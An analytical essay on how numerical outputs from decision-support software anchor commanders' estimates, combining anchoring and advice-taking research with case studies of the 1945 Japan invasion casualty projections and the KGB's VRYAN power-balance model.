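# How machine-generated numbers anchor commanders' estimates

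## What anchoring is and when following a machine's number is an error

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just encountered, called an anchor. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with general-knowledge questions and prices. It is relevant to the military because staffs increasingly use decision-support systems, which are software that gives a commander estimates, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Much of this output is numerical, such as expected casualties or an operation's chance of success.

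In an invented case, a division commander is planning a river crossing, and her briefing opens with a decision-support system's projection of 1,000 casualties. She has read the intelligence reports and has made a crossing of this kind before. Without the projection she would have estimated 400, but by the end of the briefing the figure in her plan is 640. The machine may have anchored her, but these three numbers do not show that she made a mistake. They are equally consistent with her trusting the machine far too much and with her not trusting it enough.

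### The wheel and the anchoring index

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They had prepared an earlier version of the paper, *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), for two military sponsors, the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency. In the experiment, they spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

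The anchoring index expresses the size of the pull. It is the gap between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors themselves. Jacowitz and Kahneman made such measurements more systematic in 1995. They had a separate calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. This lets researchers analyze questions with different units, such as distances and populations, together.

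If one group of officers at the river crossing saw a projection of 200 casualties and another saw 1,000, an index of 0.36 would mean that their median estimates differed by about 290 casualties (0.36 × 800). This calculation is only illustrative, because an index measured with a wheel of fortune may not apply to a casualty model.

A random spin carries no information about the United Nations, so any pull it has on an estimate is an error. A casualty model's output may contain relevant information, so some pull toward it may be justified.

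### How much weight a number deserves

Research on advice-taking has its own measure of influence. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the usual procedure, the judge-advisor system: a person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the judge moves toward the adviser's number, as a share of the distance between the two. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* treats this share as the weight that the judge assigned to the advice. The commander started at 400, the machine offered 1,000 and she finished at 640, so her weight of advice is

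(640 − 400) / (1,000 − 400) = 240 / 600 = 0.4

Whether 0.4 is a good weight depends on how accurate she and the machine are. Let σh be her typical error and σm the machine's, each a standard deviation around the true figure. Assume that neither source runs high or low on average. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that an overestimate by the machine gives no clue to whether she has overestimated too. If she puts weight w on the machine, the expected squared error of her final figure is

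(1 − w)²σh² + w²σm²

A larger w reduces the part of the error that comes from her and increases the part that comes from the machine. To find the lowest point, set the derivative to zero: −2(1 − w)σh² + 2wσm² = 0. Solving for w gives the warranted weight, the weight that the machine's number deserves:

w* = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

*Context of advice*, a chapter on advice-taking experiments, also states that the best combination weights each estimate by its relative precision. The table applies this rule to the briefing, holding the commander's own typical error at 300 casualties.

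| Machine's typical error | Warranted weight | Final estimate at that weight | Typical error at that weight | Typical error at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.2 | 520 | 268 | 300 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 700 | 212 | 216 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 880 | 134 | 190 |

If the machine's typical error is 600, the commander should have moved only to 520. By moving to 640, she gave its number twice the weight she should have. The extra weight cancelled the benefit of the advice, leaving her typical error at 300, the same as before she saw the slide. If the machine is as accurate as she is, she should have moved to 700, but stopping at 640 made her estimate only slightly less accurate. If the machine is twice as accurate as she is, she lost a good deal of the accuracy she could have gained.

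We can now define two terms from research on automation precisely. Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy justifies. The commander's same move from 400 to 640 is automation bias in the row where the machine's typical error is 600, and algorithm aversion in the rows where it is 300 or 150.

The warranted weight depends heavily on the assumption that the two sets of errors are independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the weight becomes (σh² − ρσhσm) / (σh² + σm² − 2ρσhσm). With typical errors of 300 for the commander and 600 for the machine, and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 90,000 − 90,000, so the machine's number warrants no weight. Such a correlation could easily arise if the software and the commander drew on the same intelligence reports.

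People can also create the overlap themselves by the way they ask for advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied questions that contain a number. In an example from the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024), someone asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People who ask this way gain less from averaging the answer with their own view, because the two now share a source of error. Similarly, a commander who asks her operations officer whether 1,000 sounds about right can no longer count his answer as a fully separate opinion.

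### Collins's objection

An experiment therefore cannot show anchoring bias merely by showing that people moved toward a machine's answer. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural science, makes this criticism of a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues and goes through its two experiments in detail.

In both, online workers predicted whether a student would pass or fail a class after seeing a statistical model's prediction. The experimenters said that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples consistent with that figure. Its real accuracy was much lower. In the first experiment it was 66.5% on the test set, and the experimenters then reversed eight of the model's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58% over the 36 test trials. Workers with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers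 with 10 seconds, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign that time weakens anchoring. Collins notes that the result barely reaches statistical significance. He adds that one cannot tell from disagreement with the model whether a worker is adjusting away from an anchor or deferring to the model until there is a clear reason not to.

In the second experiment, workers who had no model did better than assisted workers on the cases where the model was wrong, which Rastogi and colleagues read as harm from anchoring bias. Collins replies that the assisted workers could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the model, which would have been unreasonable given what the experimenters had told them. The assisted workers did markedly better on the cases where the model was right, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Collins thinks the model's prediction is better understood as a Bayesian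 prior, a starting belief whose strength depends on how much reason there is to think its source is reliable.

Collins seems to be right about the use of the word "bias", but his argument doesn't account for the difference between the weight that a person's information supports and the weight that the machine's real accuracy supports. Suppose the contractor tells the commander that the software's typical error is 150 when it is really 600. She reasons correctly from that figure, gives the software's estimate a weight of 0.8 and plans for 880 casualties. Her typical error is now about 484, far worse than the 300 she would have had without the software. She has committed no fallacy, so the remedy would be to test the software, not to train her to resist anchors.

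Collins also claims that the usual problem is anchors being "too weak, not too strong". He reanalyses data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which some participants could alter an algorithm's forecasts. Among those who chose to use the algorithm, participants who could change ten of its forecasts made them worse on average, while those who could only adjust forecasts by up to ten did about as well as the algorithm alone. This is direct evidence of too much adjustment. He also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. That result supports his claim less than it appears to, because a team can fall short of its better member either when the person distrusts a good machine or when the person trusts a bad one.

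His claim is most plausible for statistical tasks in which the algorithm has a measured record and beats unaided people. A casualty model for a river crossing may have no such record, and then nobody can say which row of the table applies.

### Seeing the number first or second

Anchoring experiments and advice experiments differ in when people see the number. In the standard anchoring design, which is number-first, people see the number before they record any estimate. In the judge-advisor system, a number-after design, people record an estimate, then see the adviser's number and revise. Schweickart (2015), in the psychology doctoral thesis *Information Uptake*, compares the two procedures and notes that writers on anchoring tend to describe numbers as contaminating people's beliefs automatically, while writers on advice describe people as conservative and quick to reject what others tell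 them.

The designs measure different things. A number-first experiment can only compare groups that saw different numbers. It cannot yield a weight of advice for any individual, because nobody recorded the 400 from which the commander would have started. A simple model connects the weight of advice to the anchoring index. Suppose that every officer would privately have said 400 and gives weight w to the projection. The group that sees 200 ends at 400(1 − w) + 200w, and the group that sees 1,000 ends at 400(1 − w) + 1,000w. The difference is 800w. Dividing it by the gap of 800 between the projections gives an anchoring index of w.

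In this model, the wheel's index of 0.36 and the commander's weight of 0.4 describe nearly the same amount of pull. The wheel's index counts as strong anchoring because a random number deserves no weight. The commander's weight counts as heavy discounting if the adviser is as accurate as the judge and deserves 0.5, or is more accurate and deserves 0.8. Anchoring researchers can therefore report that people are too easily led without contradicting Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), who report in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that people often give advice too little weight relative to their own opinions and would make better point estimates (single numbers given without a range) if they gave it more.

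The order also changes what people do. In three of Schweickart's experiments, participants estimated the populations of countries, received figures for some of them and then estimated again. They used the figures more when the source was more credible, mainly because more of them adopted the figure outright. When they could see their own earlier estimate, they were more likely to reject the figure they received. Averages can hide such all-or-nothing responses. If four commanders out of ten adopt the machine's estimate of 1,000 and six stay at 400, their mean is 640, though none of them chose a number near that.

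People do not always end up closer to a number when they see it before making their own estimate. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared, in five studies, giving people advice before they formed a view with giving it afterwards. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of them ended close to it than people who had judged first. *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of the research, adds that people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Both orders led to better decisions than no advice. Showing the number first can therefore lead people to keep too much of a bad number and to move away from a good one.

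### Why a number pulls

Psychologists disagree about the mechanism, and the rival explanations predict different things about a machine source.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a later version of this explanation, people adjust in steps, test each value for plausibility and stop when they reach a plausible one. A commander who considers anything between 300 and 700 casualties plausible would work down from a projection of 1,000 and stop near 700, but would work up from a projection of 200 and stop near 300. Under this explanation, the anchor should have the same effect whether it came from software or from a wheel. Haste should strengthen the effect because the commander has less time to adjust.

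Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction about haste in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were about double or half the true length. Estimates after high and low hints differed by about 1,567 kilometres on average, a very large effect. A time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124, but the hurried group did not show significantly more anchoring. That group also did not report feeling more time pressure than the others, which weakens the test. Still, none of the four studies found an effect of time, and Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the model but keep working on adjustment models of some kind.

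One possible cause of anchoring is a reluctance to make changes that look large. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants, who were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the maximum allowed. If this carries over to military software, a commander would be less willing to take 400 off a machine's projection if the program capped changes at 500 than if it capped them at 1,000, even though the cap provides no information about the enemy.

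Another explanation is selective retrieval, which *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) describes. When people ask themselves whether the anchor could be the right answer, they search memory for reasons why it might be. They then reject the anchor, but the reasons remain in mind. The commander considers 1,000, remembers a crossing that went badly under artillery fire, decides that 1,000 is too high and gives an estimate still influenced by that memory. If anchoring works this way, distrusting the software would do little to protect her once she had seriously considered its number, and her decisions would probably shift along with her estimates.

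Brewer and colleagues tested whether anchors also shift choices. They asked some HIV-positive patients whether the chance of infecting a partner after a condom broke was more or less than 1%, and others whether it was more or less than 90%. The average estimates were 43% in the first group and 64% in the second. The treatments that the patients recommended did not differ between the groups, and the same was true among physicians in a second experiment. The result is evidence against a simple version of selective retrieval. It also suggests that the commander's estimate may move by 240 casualties without changing her decision to cross. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce key results for the retrieval theory, and Röseler and colleagues describe it as falsified.

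The remaining explanation is that people infer that someone offered the number for a reason, since a staff officer does not normally put an arbitrary figure on a slide. If so, the number's influence should grow with the reputation of the software and disappear when the commander knows the number is meaningless. This explanation fits Schweickart's findings on credible sources and comes closest to the behaviour Collins defends. It is incomplete if people also respond to numbers they know to be uninformative, as *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) maintains.

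*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a more recent preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, sought to compare the theories. Mental load and more extreme anchors increased the effect, while anchors that carried less information about the answer reduced it. On balance, the results favoured adjustment and accounts that tie anchoring to noise in people's judgments, and counted against selective retrieval. For a machine source, the finding about less informative anchors is probably the most important, because it implies that people take some account of how informative a number is, though not necessarily enough.

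Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* that some anchoring may be a rational use of limited time and mental effort, even when people adjust too little from the anchor. A commander with forty decisions to make before dark might reasonably accept a rougher estimate on one of them.

### What replicates

The basic anchoring effect is one of the more reliable findings in psychology. For *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. They found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which is large by the field's conventions and remained large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies rather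 than sampling chance, so 0.825 is a poor guide to any particular setting.

Results are weakest for numbers unrelated to the question. Schley and Weingarten report reduced or null effects for random numbers, anchors measured on a different dimension, and incidental anchors, which people just happen to see. In the river crossing, an incidental anchor might be the number of a hill on the map.

Wilson and colleagues gave the best-known argument that a meaningless number can influence a judgment even when people don't directly compare the two, provided they pay the number enough attention. In their first study, of 116 students, everyone in the anchor groups drew a slip marked 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations and others with the number of physicians in the phone book. All the students then estimated the number of countries, and those who had drawn the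 number gave higher estimates. The statistical evidence was modest (p < .05), and later work has cast doubt on the broader claim. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a post on a blog about replication, concluded that the effect does not hold up and notes that David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2020. Röseler and colleagues cite two failed attempts to reproduce an effect of numbers flashed too briefly to notice.

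A projection of 1,000 casualties is very different from these fragile cases, because it answers the commander's question in the same units and comes from a source she has some reason to respect. Experiments therefore give good reason to expect that it will shift her estimate toward 1,000, but some shift is warranted here. Being influenced by a number known to be meaningless would indisputably be an error, but the evidence for such effects is the weakest.

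Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce anchoring somewhat. Wilson and colleagues found that knowledgeable people were less susceptible to arbitrary numbers, and in the metastudy people who felt they knew more showed smaller effects. At present, however, an army could not select officers for resistance to anchors, because it has no reliable way to identify them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that existing scores do not measure individual susceptibility reliably. Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, still found no conditions under which the scores are reliable, and raises the possibility that people have no stable differences in susceptibility.

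## Casualty projections for the invasion of Japan, 1945

In the summer of 1945, American officers had to estimate how many casualties their own side would suffer in an attack, as the hypothetical commander did at the river crossing. They had no software and worked from the losses of earlier campaigns. Many of their figures survive, along with their colleagues' objections and their superiors' changes.

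American forces planned to land on southern Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November 1945, and on the Tokyo Plain about four months later. On 14 June Admiral William Leahy, President Harry Truman's chief of staff, told the service chiefs that Truman wanted an estimate of the killed and wounded. Truman meant to choose the course that would lose the fewest American lives. *The Final Months of the War With Japan*, a study from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes how this request unsettled the planners, who thought the Kyushu landing was already decided. Admiral Donald Duncan told a colleague by telephone that it was "late in the day to be making decisions".

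### The planners' table

The Joint War Plans Committee, which drafted war plans for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered within a day. Its *Details of the Campaign Against Japan* (JWPC 369/1, 1945) began with a warning that nobody could estimate the losses accurately. Pacific landings had ranged from the short, bloody battle of Tarawa to an unopposed landing at Lingayen, and the committee could not predict whether Kyushu would be more like Okinawa or Leyte. It then offered what it called an "educated guess" at the losses for three possible courses of the campaign.

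| Sequence of operations | Killed | Wounded | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Kyushu, then Tokyo Plain | 40,000 | 150,000 | 3,500 | 193,500 |
| Southern Kyushu, then northwestern Kyushu | 25,000 | 105,000 | 2,500 | 132,500 |
| Southern Kyushu, northwestern Kyushu, then Tokyo Plain | 46,000 | 170,000 | 4,000 | 220,000 |

The committee noted that losses are heaviest during the assault from the sea, and that losses on land depend on the length of the campaign and the strength of the resistance. It gave no formula and did not explain how it got from these principles to 193,500.

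Historians have since derived figures for each area by subtraction. The third sequence adds only the Tokyo Plain to the second, so the Tokyo Plain accounts for 87,500 casualties. Subtracting 87,500 from the first sequence leaves 106,000 for southern Kyushu. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cautions that the planners were estimating whole sequences, so an attack on one area alone might have caused a different number of casualties. The CIA's copy of the planning maps lists 766,700 troops for southern Kyushu and 1,026,000 for the Tokyo Plain, so the derived casualties are about 14% and 9% of the forces, respectively.

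Two headquarters in the Pacific projected similar casualties for the first 30 days of the invasion of southern Kyushu. General Douglas MacArthur's staff projected 50,800 battle casualties, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's staff projected 49,000. For the first 90 days, MacArthur's staff projected 105,050 battle casualties, plus 12,600 non-battle casualties.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates may have shared errors. Both the committee and MacArthur's staff expected about half as many defenders as American intelligence would count by August. The three estimates may also have shared a method. According to the *Love Dupuy Collection*, an online archive on casualty estimation, much American casualty estimation in the Second World War relied on two Army medical publications based on loss tables from the First. It is unclear whether any of the three staffs used those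 tables for Kyushu.

### What the President heard

The committee recommended giving its memorandum to Truman. The twelve copies went first to senior planners and their secretaries. On 16 June the Joint Planning Staff, which reviewed the committee's work, cut the whole casualty table and put no other casualty figures in its place. It also cut the troop total of 766,700 from the text.

Major General J. E. Hull, the Army's director of operations, asked his staff for the actual losses in recent campaigns. He put them into a digest for General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to read to the President.

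Marshall asked MacArthur for his casualty estimate, and MacArthur sent a figure of 105,050. Marshall cabled again, stressing Truman's concern about casualties and asking whether the figure was for medical planning or was a real prediction. MacArthur answered that it was a cautious planning figure and that actual losses would probably be far lower, but he offered no lower number. Many readers have taken Marshall's second cable as a hint that the first answer was too high to use.

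McFarland (1945), the Joint Chiefs' secretary, recorded the 18 June White House meeting in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*. Marshall read out Hull's digest, beginning with the case for landing on Kyushu. On casualties, he read that it was wrong to give any estimate in numbers because Pacific experience was so varied, and then he read out the losses in five campaigns.

| Campaign | Japanese losses per American casualty | Japanese killed or captured | American casualties |
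|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 5 | 156,000 | 31,000 |
| Leyte | 4.6 | 78,000 | 17,000 |
| Okinawa (count incomplete) | 2 | 81,000 | 41,700, including 7,700 Navy |
| Iwo Jima | 1.25 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Normandy, first 30 days | not given | not given | 42,000 |

Marshall added that 310,165 Japanese and 13,742 Americans had been killed in MacArthur's operations since March 1944, a ratio of 22 to 1. This comparison was much more favorable than the table. It left out the American wounded and missing, as well as all losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, which were not MacArthur's operations.

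Despite its warning against numbers, the digest contained a forecast. Marshall read aloud that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should not exceed "the price we have paid for Luzon", which was 31,000. MacArthur's staff had estimated 50,800 for the same period, 64% more. Its figures had reached Washington the day before, but McFarland recorded no mention of them.

Leahy objected to the comparison. He said the troops on Okinawa had lost 35% and the fighting on Kyushu would be similar, so the same percentage would give a good estimate. He asked how many troops would take part. Admiral Ernest King, the Chief of Naval Operations, expected a figure between Luzon and Okinawa, because Kyushu allowed landings on three fronts and had more room for maneuver. Marshall gave the troop total as 766,700. The minutes do not show anyone multiplying it by 35%. Truman approved the Kyushu operation and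 postponed the decision on Tokyo.

The editors of the State Department's edition of the minutes note that the full memorandum behind Marshall's digest apparently never reached the President.

### One invasion, several answers

Leahy's multiplication is easy to finish:

0.35 × 766,700 ≈ 268,000 casualties

By comparison, Marshall's ceiling of 31,000 was about 4% of the same force, though it covered only the first month. The larger figure depends on a questionable choice of base. Historians who examined the operational orders put the number of troops who would actually land at about 350,000. Leahy's percentage also seems to refer to a landing force, since 41,700 casualties are 35% of about 119,000 men, and the Kyushu landing force was about three times the one at Okinawa. Applied to troops landing, the Okinawa rate gives

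0.35 × 350,000 = 122,500

This is fairly close to the planners' implied 106,000. Defining "troops" differently has cut the estimate by more than half, even though the reference campaign is the same.

Marshall's table omits the number of Americans who fought on Luzon, so it can't be used to calculate a comparable loss rate for that campaign. It does allow a second method, dividing the expected number of defenders by the Japanese losses per American casualty. For the 350,000 defenders Marshall expected, the Luzon ratio gives 350,000 / 5 = 70,000 American casualties and the Okinawa ratio gives 350,000 / 2 = 175,000. The table below repeats the calculation for the August 1945 intelligence estimate and for the number of defenders that Japanese documents revealed after the war. These results are all later calculations, not wartime estimates.

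| Reference campaign | 350,000 defenders (forecast in June) | 600,000 (estimate in August) | 900,000 (postwar figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luzon | 70,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Okinawa | 175,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Iwo Jima | 280,000 | 480,000 | 720,000 |

The method assumes that the Americans would have fought until they had killed or captured every defender on the island. They planned to take only the south, so the totals are probably too high as forecasts, but they are still useful for comparing the effects of the two inputs. Replacing Luzon with Okinawa multiplies the total by 2.5, while raising the number of defenders from 350,000 to 600,000 multiplies it by 1.7. Choosing the wrong campaign could therefore cause a larger error than missing the whole build-up that American intelligence found that summer.

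### The build-up on Kyushu

Marshall's figure of 350,000 defenders came from a forecast that intelligence staffs first made in mid-1944. They expected six combat divisions and two depot divisions, which trained and supplied replacements, on Kyushu by the invasion date. The six combat divisions were already there by the day of the White House meeting, but American analysts had not yet detected all of them.

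Intercepted radio messages soon revealed the build-up. The Military Intelligence Service estimated 300,000 troops on 16 June, 455,000 on 21 July, 534,000 on 2 August and nearly 600,000 soon afterwards. According to the minutes of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Marshall spoke of about 500,000 at the Potsdam conference in July. The analysts eventually identified all 14 combat divisions on the island but still underestimated the number of men. *The Invasion That Didn't Happen*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, concludes that wartime casualty estimates were usually based on underestimates of enemy strength.

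MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, warned on 29 July that the Americans might end up attacking at a ratio of one to one, "which is not the recipe for victory". On 4 August the war planners recommended that commanders prepare alternative landing sites. Yet the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence found no record that anyone revised the casualty estimates.

Marshall asked MacArthur for his opinion of the alternatives. MacArthur replied that he did not believe the reported strengths, because intelligence before his operations had always shown a build-up that proved false. According to the Center's study, however, when assessments based on intercepts were wrong during his campaigns, they tended to be too low. The atomic bombings and Japan's surrender ended the discussion.

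### Where half a million came from

The figures that became famous after the war were much higher than the planners' totals. In a January 1953 letter, Truman wrote that Marshall had told him at Potsdam to expect at least a quarter of a million casualties and perhaps a million. By 1955 he was claiming that the bomb had saved 500,000 American lives.

Casualties include the wounded and missing, so a claim of a quarter of a million casualties is very different from a claim of half a million dead. For the sequence with the most casualties, the committee projected 220,000, of which 46,000, or 21%, were deaths. At that proportion, a quarter of a million casualties would include about 52,000 dead, and half a million dead would mean about 2.4 million casualties.

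*Reconsidering Truman's Claim of 'Half a Million American Lives'* (Bernstein, 1999) calls the claim a myth and sets out to explain how it was constructed. Mises Wire, an advocacy site, quotes Bernstein's conclusion that the half million was "a post-war creation". According to a letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Myth of Lives Saved by A-Bombs*, Bernstein had earlier put the number of lives saved at 40,000 to 50,000, and perhaps as few as 20,000. This estimate is close to the range of deaths in JWPC 369/1. Rufus Miles, a former government official, had also attacked the "strange myth" of half a million lives in a 1985 article.

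The drafts of Truman's letter support part of their case. His handwritten version had only the quarter-million figure. His staff added the one million figure so that he would not appear to contradict a 1947 article by Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War. *Casualty Estimates for the Invasion of Japan*, a university paper, similarly finds that leaders of the atomic bomb project joined the casualty debate only after the bombings, when the public wanted a justification.

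D. M. Giangreco and Richard Frank, on the other side, point to high figures that circulated during the war. In an August 1944 paper, planners for the Joint Chiefs used the ratio from Saipan, where roughly one American had died for every seven Japanese soldiers, to project that half a million Americans might die defeating Japan. In a memorandum he gave Truman on 30 May 1945, former president Herbert Hoover put the number of lives at stake at 500,000 to 1,000,000. Army officers who reviewed the memorandum for Marshall thought even the lower figure was much too high.

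The question was still open in July. In a letter dated 21 July, the physicist William Shockley proposed wider casualty studies, according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog that draws on Giangreco's work. Nofi, in *Book Review*, considers Giangreco's 1997 article the first detailed analysis of the calculations and thinks it has withstood criticism well. Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* asks whether his 2003 article might end the controversy.

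The figure of half a million deaths dates from 1944, so Giangreco and Frank are right that it was not invented after the war. But that does not show that the planners of June 1945 believed it, and their own table for the President gave a maximum of 46,000 killed. Bernstein is more convincing on what the staff expected that month. His lower figures are a less reliable guide to the casualties an invasion would have caused, because the planners assumed in June that there would be far fewer defenders than were on Kyushu by August.

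### Whether an early number held later ones

Researchers cannot calculate an anchoring index or a weight of advice for 1945, because there was only one President and one briefing, and no one recorded Truman's estimate beforehand. The numbers also came from people whose reasons and interests their colleagues could question. Marshall could ask MacArthur what his figures meant, and Leahy could dispute the choice of Luzon because he knew about Okinawa. Researchers therefore cannot infer from this case whether officers would challenge a program's number as readily, especially if they could not see which past battles it was based on.

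Some of the evidence counts against a strong anchoring effect. Hoover's figure preceded the committee's paper by two weeks, yet the committee's highest death toll was less than a tenth of his lower bound. If its members knew of his memorandum, it did not move their estimate much. Truman heard the Luzon figure before Leahy challenged it, but at the end of the meeting he still said he hoped to avoid "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other". Before the briefing, Hull had described Truman as very disturbed by the losses on Okinawa, so Truman already had his own comparison.

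King's estimate that casualties would fall somewhere between those of Luzon and Okinawa resembles adjustment from a first number. But a careful officer might equally have given that estimate if he thought Kyushu's terrain was better than Okinawa's and its defenders were more determined than those on Luzon. The minutes record only the reason about terrain.

The officers' motives explain the missing table and MacArthur's disclaimer better than anchoring does. Anchoring changes what people believe, but these officers already had higher estimates and kept them out of the briefing, apparently because they worried about the President's reaction. The change to a million in Truman's letter brought the figure closer to an earlier published number, as anchoring might, but his staff made that change deliberately.

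The best candidate for an anchor is the forecast of six divisions, which analysts kept for about a year. When they discovered two Japanese army headquarters on Kyushu in the spring of 1945, they took this as support for the forecast, because a Japanese army normally had three divisions. But they raised their troop count whenever they confirmed a new unit, and they abandoned the forecast within days of the July intercepts that contradicted it. Their rule of waiting for confirmation would have made their count lag behind the build-up with or without an anchor. The casualty estimates did not change, but there was little time to revise them, because the Joint Chiefs were still arranging a meeting on the Kyushu build-up when the first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima.

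## The KGB computer model that scored Soviet power against American power

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began using a computer program that compared the country's overall strength with that of the United States and expressed the result as a single number. The KGB wanted to use it to warn Soviet leaders if their country became weak enough to tempt the Americans into a surprise nuclear attack.

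Most public knowledge of the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It covers the early 1980s, when many Soviet officials spoke and acted as if they expected such an attack. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015), which collects declassified documents, published the review after a 12-year fight for its release.

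The Board calls the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Writers also use the name, often shortened to RYAN or RYaN, for the KGB's worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing to attack. That search, Operation RYAN, began in 1981, two years after the program.

### From 40,000 inputs to one score

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s. According to the Advisory Board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without a computer model. The Politburo approved the idea.

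The model's database held 40,000 elements. The Board's sources said these reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War, but the Board did not know what the elements were. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from economists and military experts.

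Each element had a weight, and the software continually recalculated the total. The weights remain unknown, so outsiders cannot check whether, say, steel production counted for more than missile accuracy. Using the Second World War as a guide raises the same difficulty as choosing between Luzon and Okinawa in 1945. Industrial capacity helped decide a war that lasted for years, but it might matter much less in a nuclear exchange that was over in a day.

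The model set American power at 100 and gave Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The score of 45 is the only dated score in the Board's review. The Board describes it as a decline but gives no earlier score, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

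Because the American side always stood at 100, the Soviet score could fall even if Soviet strength stayed the same. The Board gives no formula, but suppose the score was simply the Soviet total divided by the American total. A 12.5% rise in assessed American strength would then have lowered it from 45 to the threshold:

45 / 112.5 = 0.40

An 11% fall in assessed Soviet strength would have done the same.

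The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The review also mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of crossing the threshold. Government censors removed the words that introduce both statements, so readers cannot tell who made them or how reliable the Board thought the source was. The Board found no evidence of Politburo contingency plans based on the score, and writes that the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* goes further, claiming in its headline that the program helped the country decide when to launch a nuclear war.

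### How reports from abroad could lower the score

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB ordered its stations abroad, known as residencies, to look for evidence. In February 1983 headquarters told residencies in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. During the operation, Moscow asked for information on blood drives, slaughterhouses, post offices and the movement of gold on Wall Street.

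The best-documented residency is London, where Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel who defected in 1985, had been second in command. According to the Advisory Board, none of the London political officers working on these requests believed that an attack was imminent. They often missed the two-week deadline but still forwarded whatever they could find. In March 1984 the residency sent Moscow a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in England, as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. Headquarters praised the residency's report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

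The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Blood drives are evidence of an approaching war only if they are more common before wars than at other times. Headquarters seems to have collected examples without comparing their number with that of an ordinary year. KGB reports also usually left out the specific source. If two residencies forwarded the same news story, analysts in Moscow could easily have mistaken it for two independent warnings.

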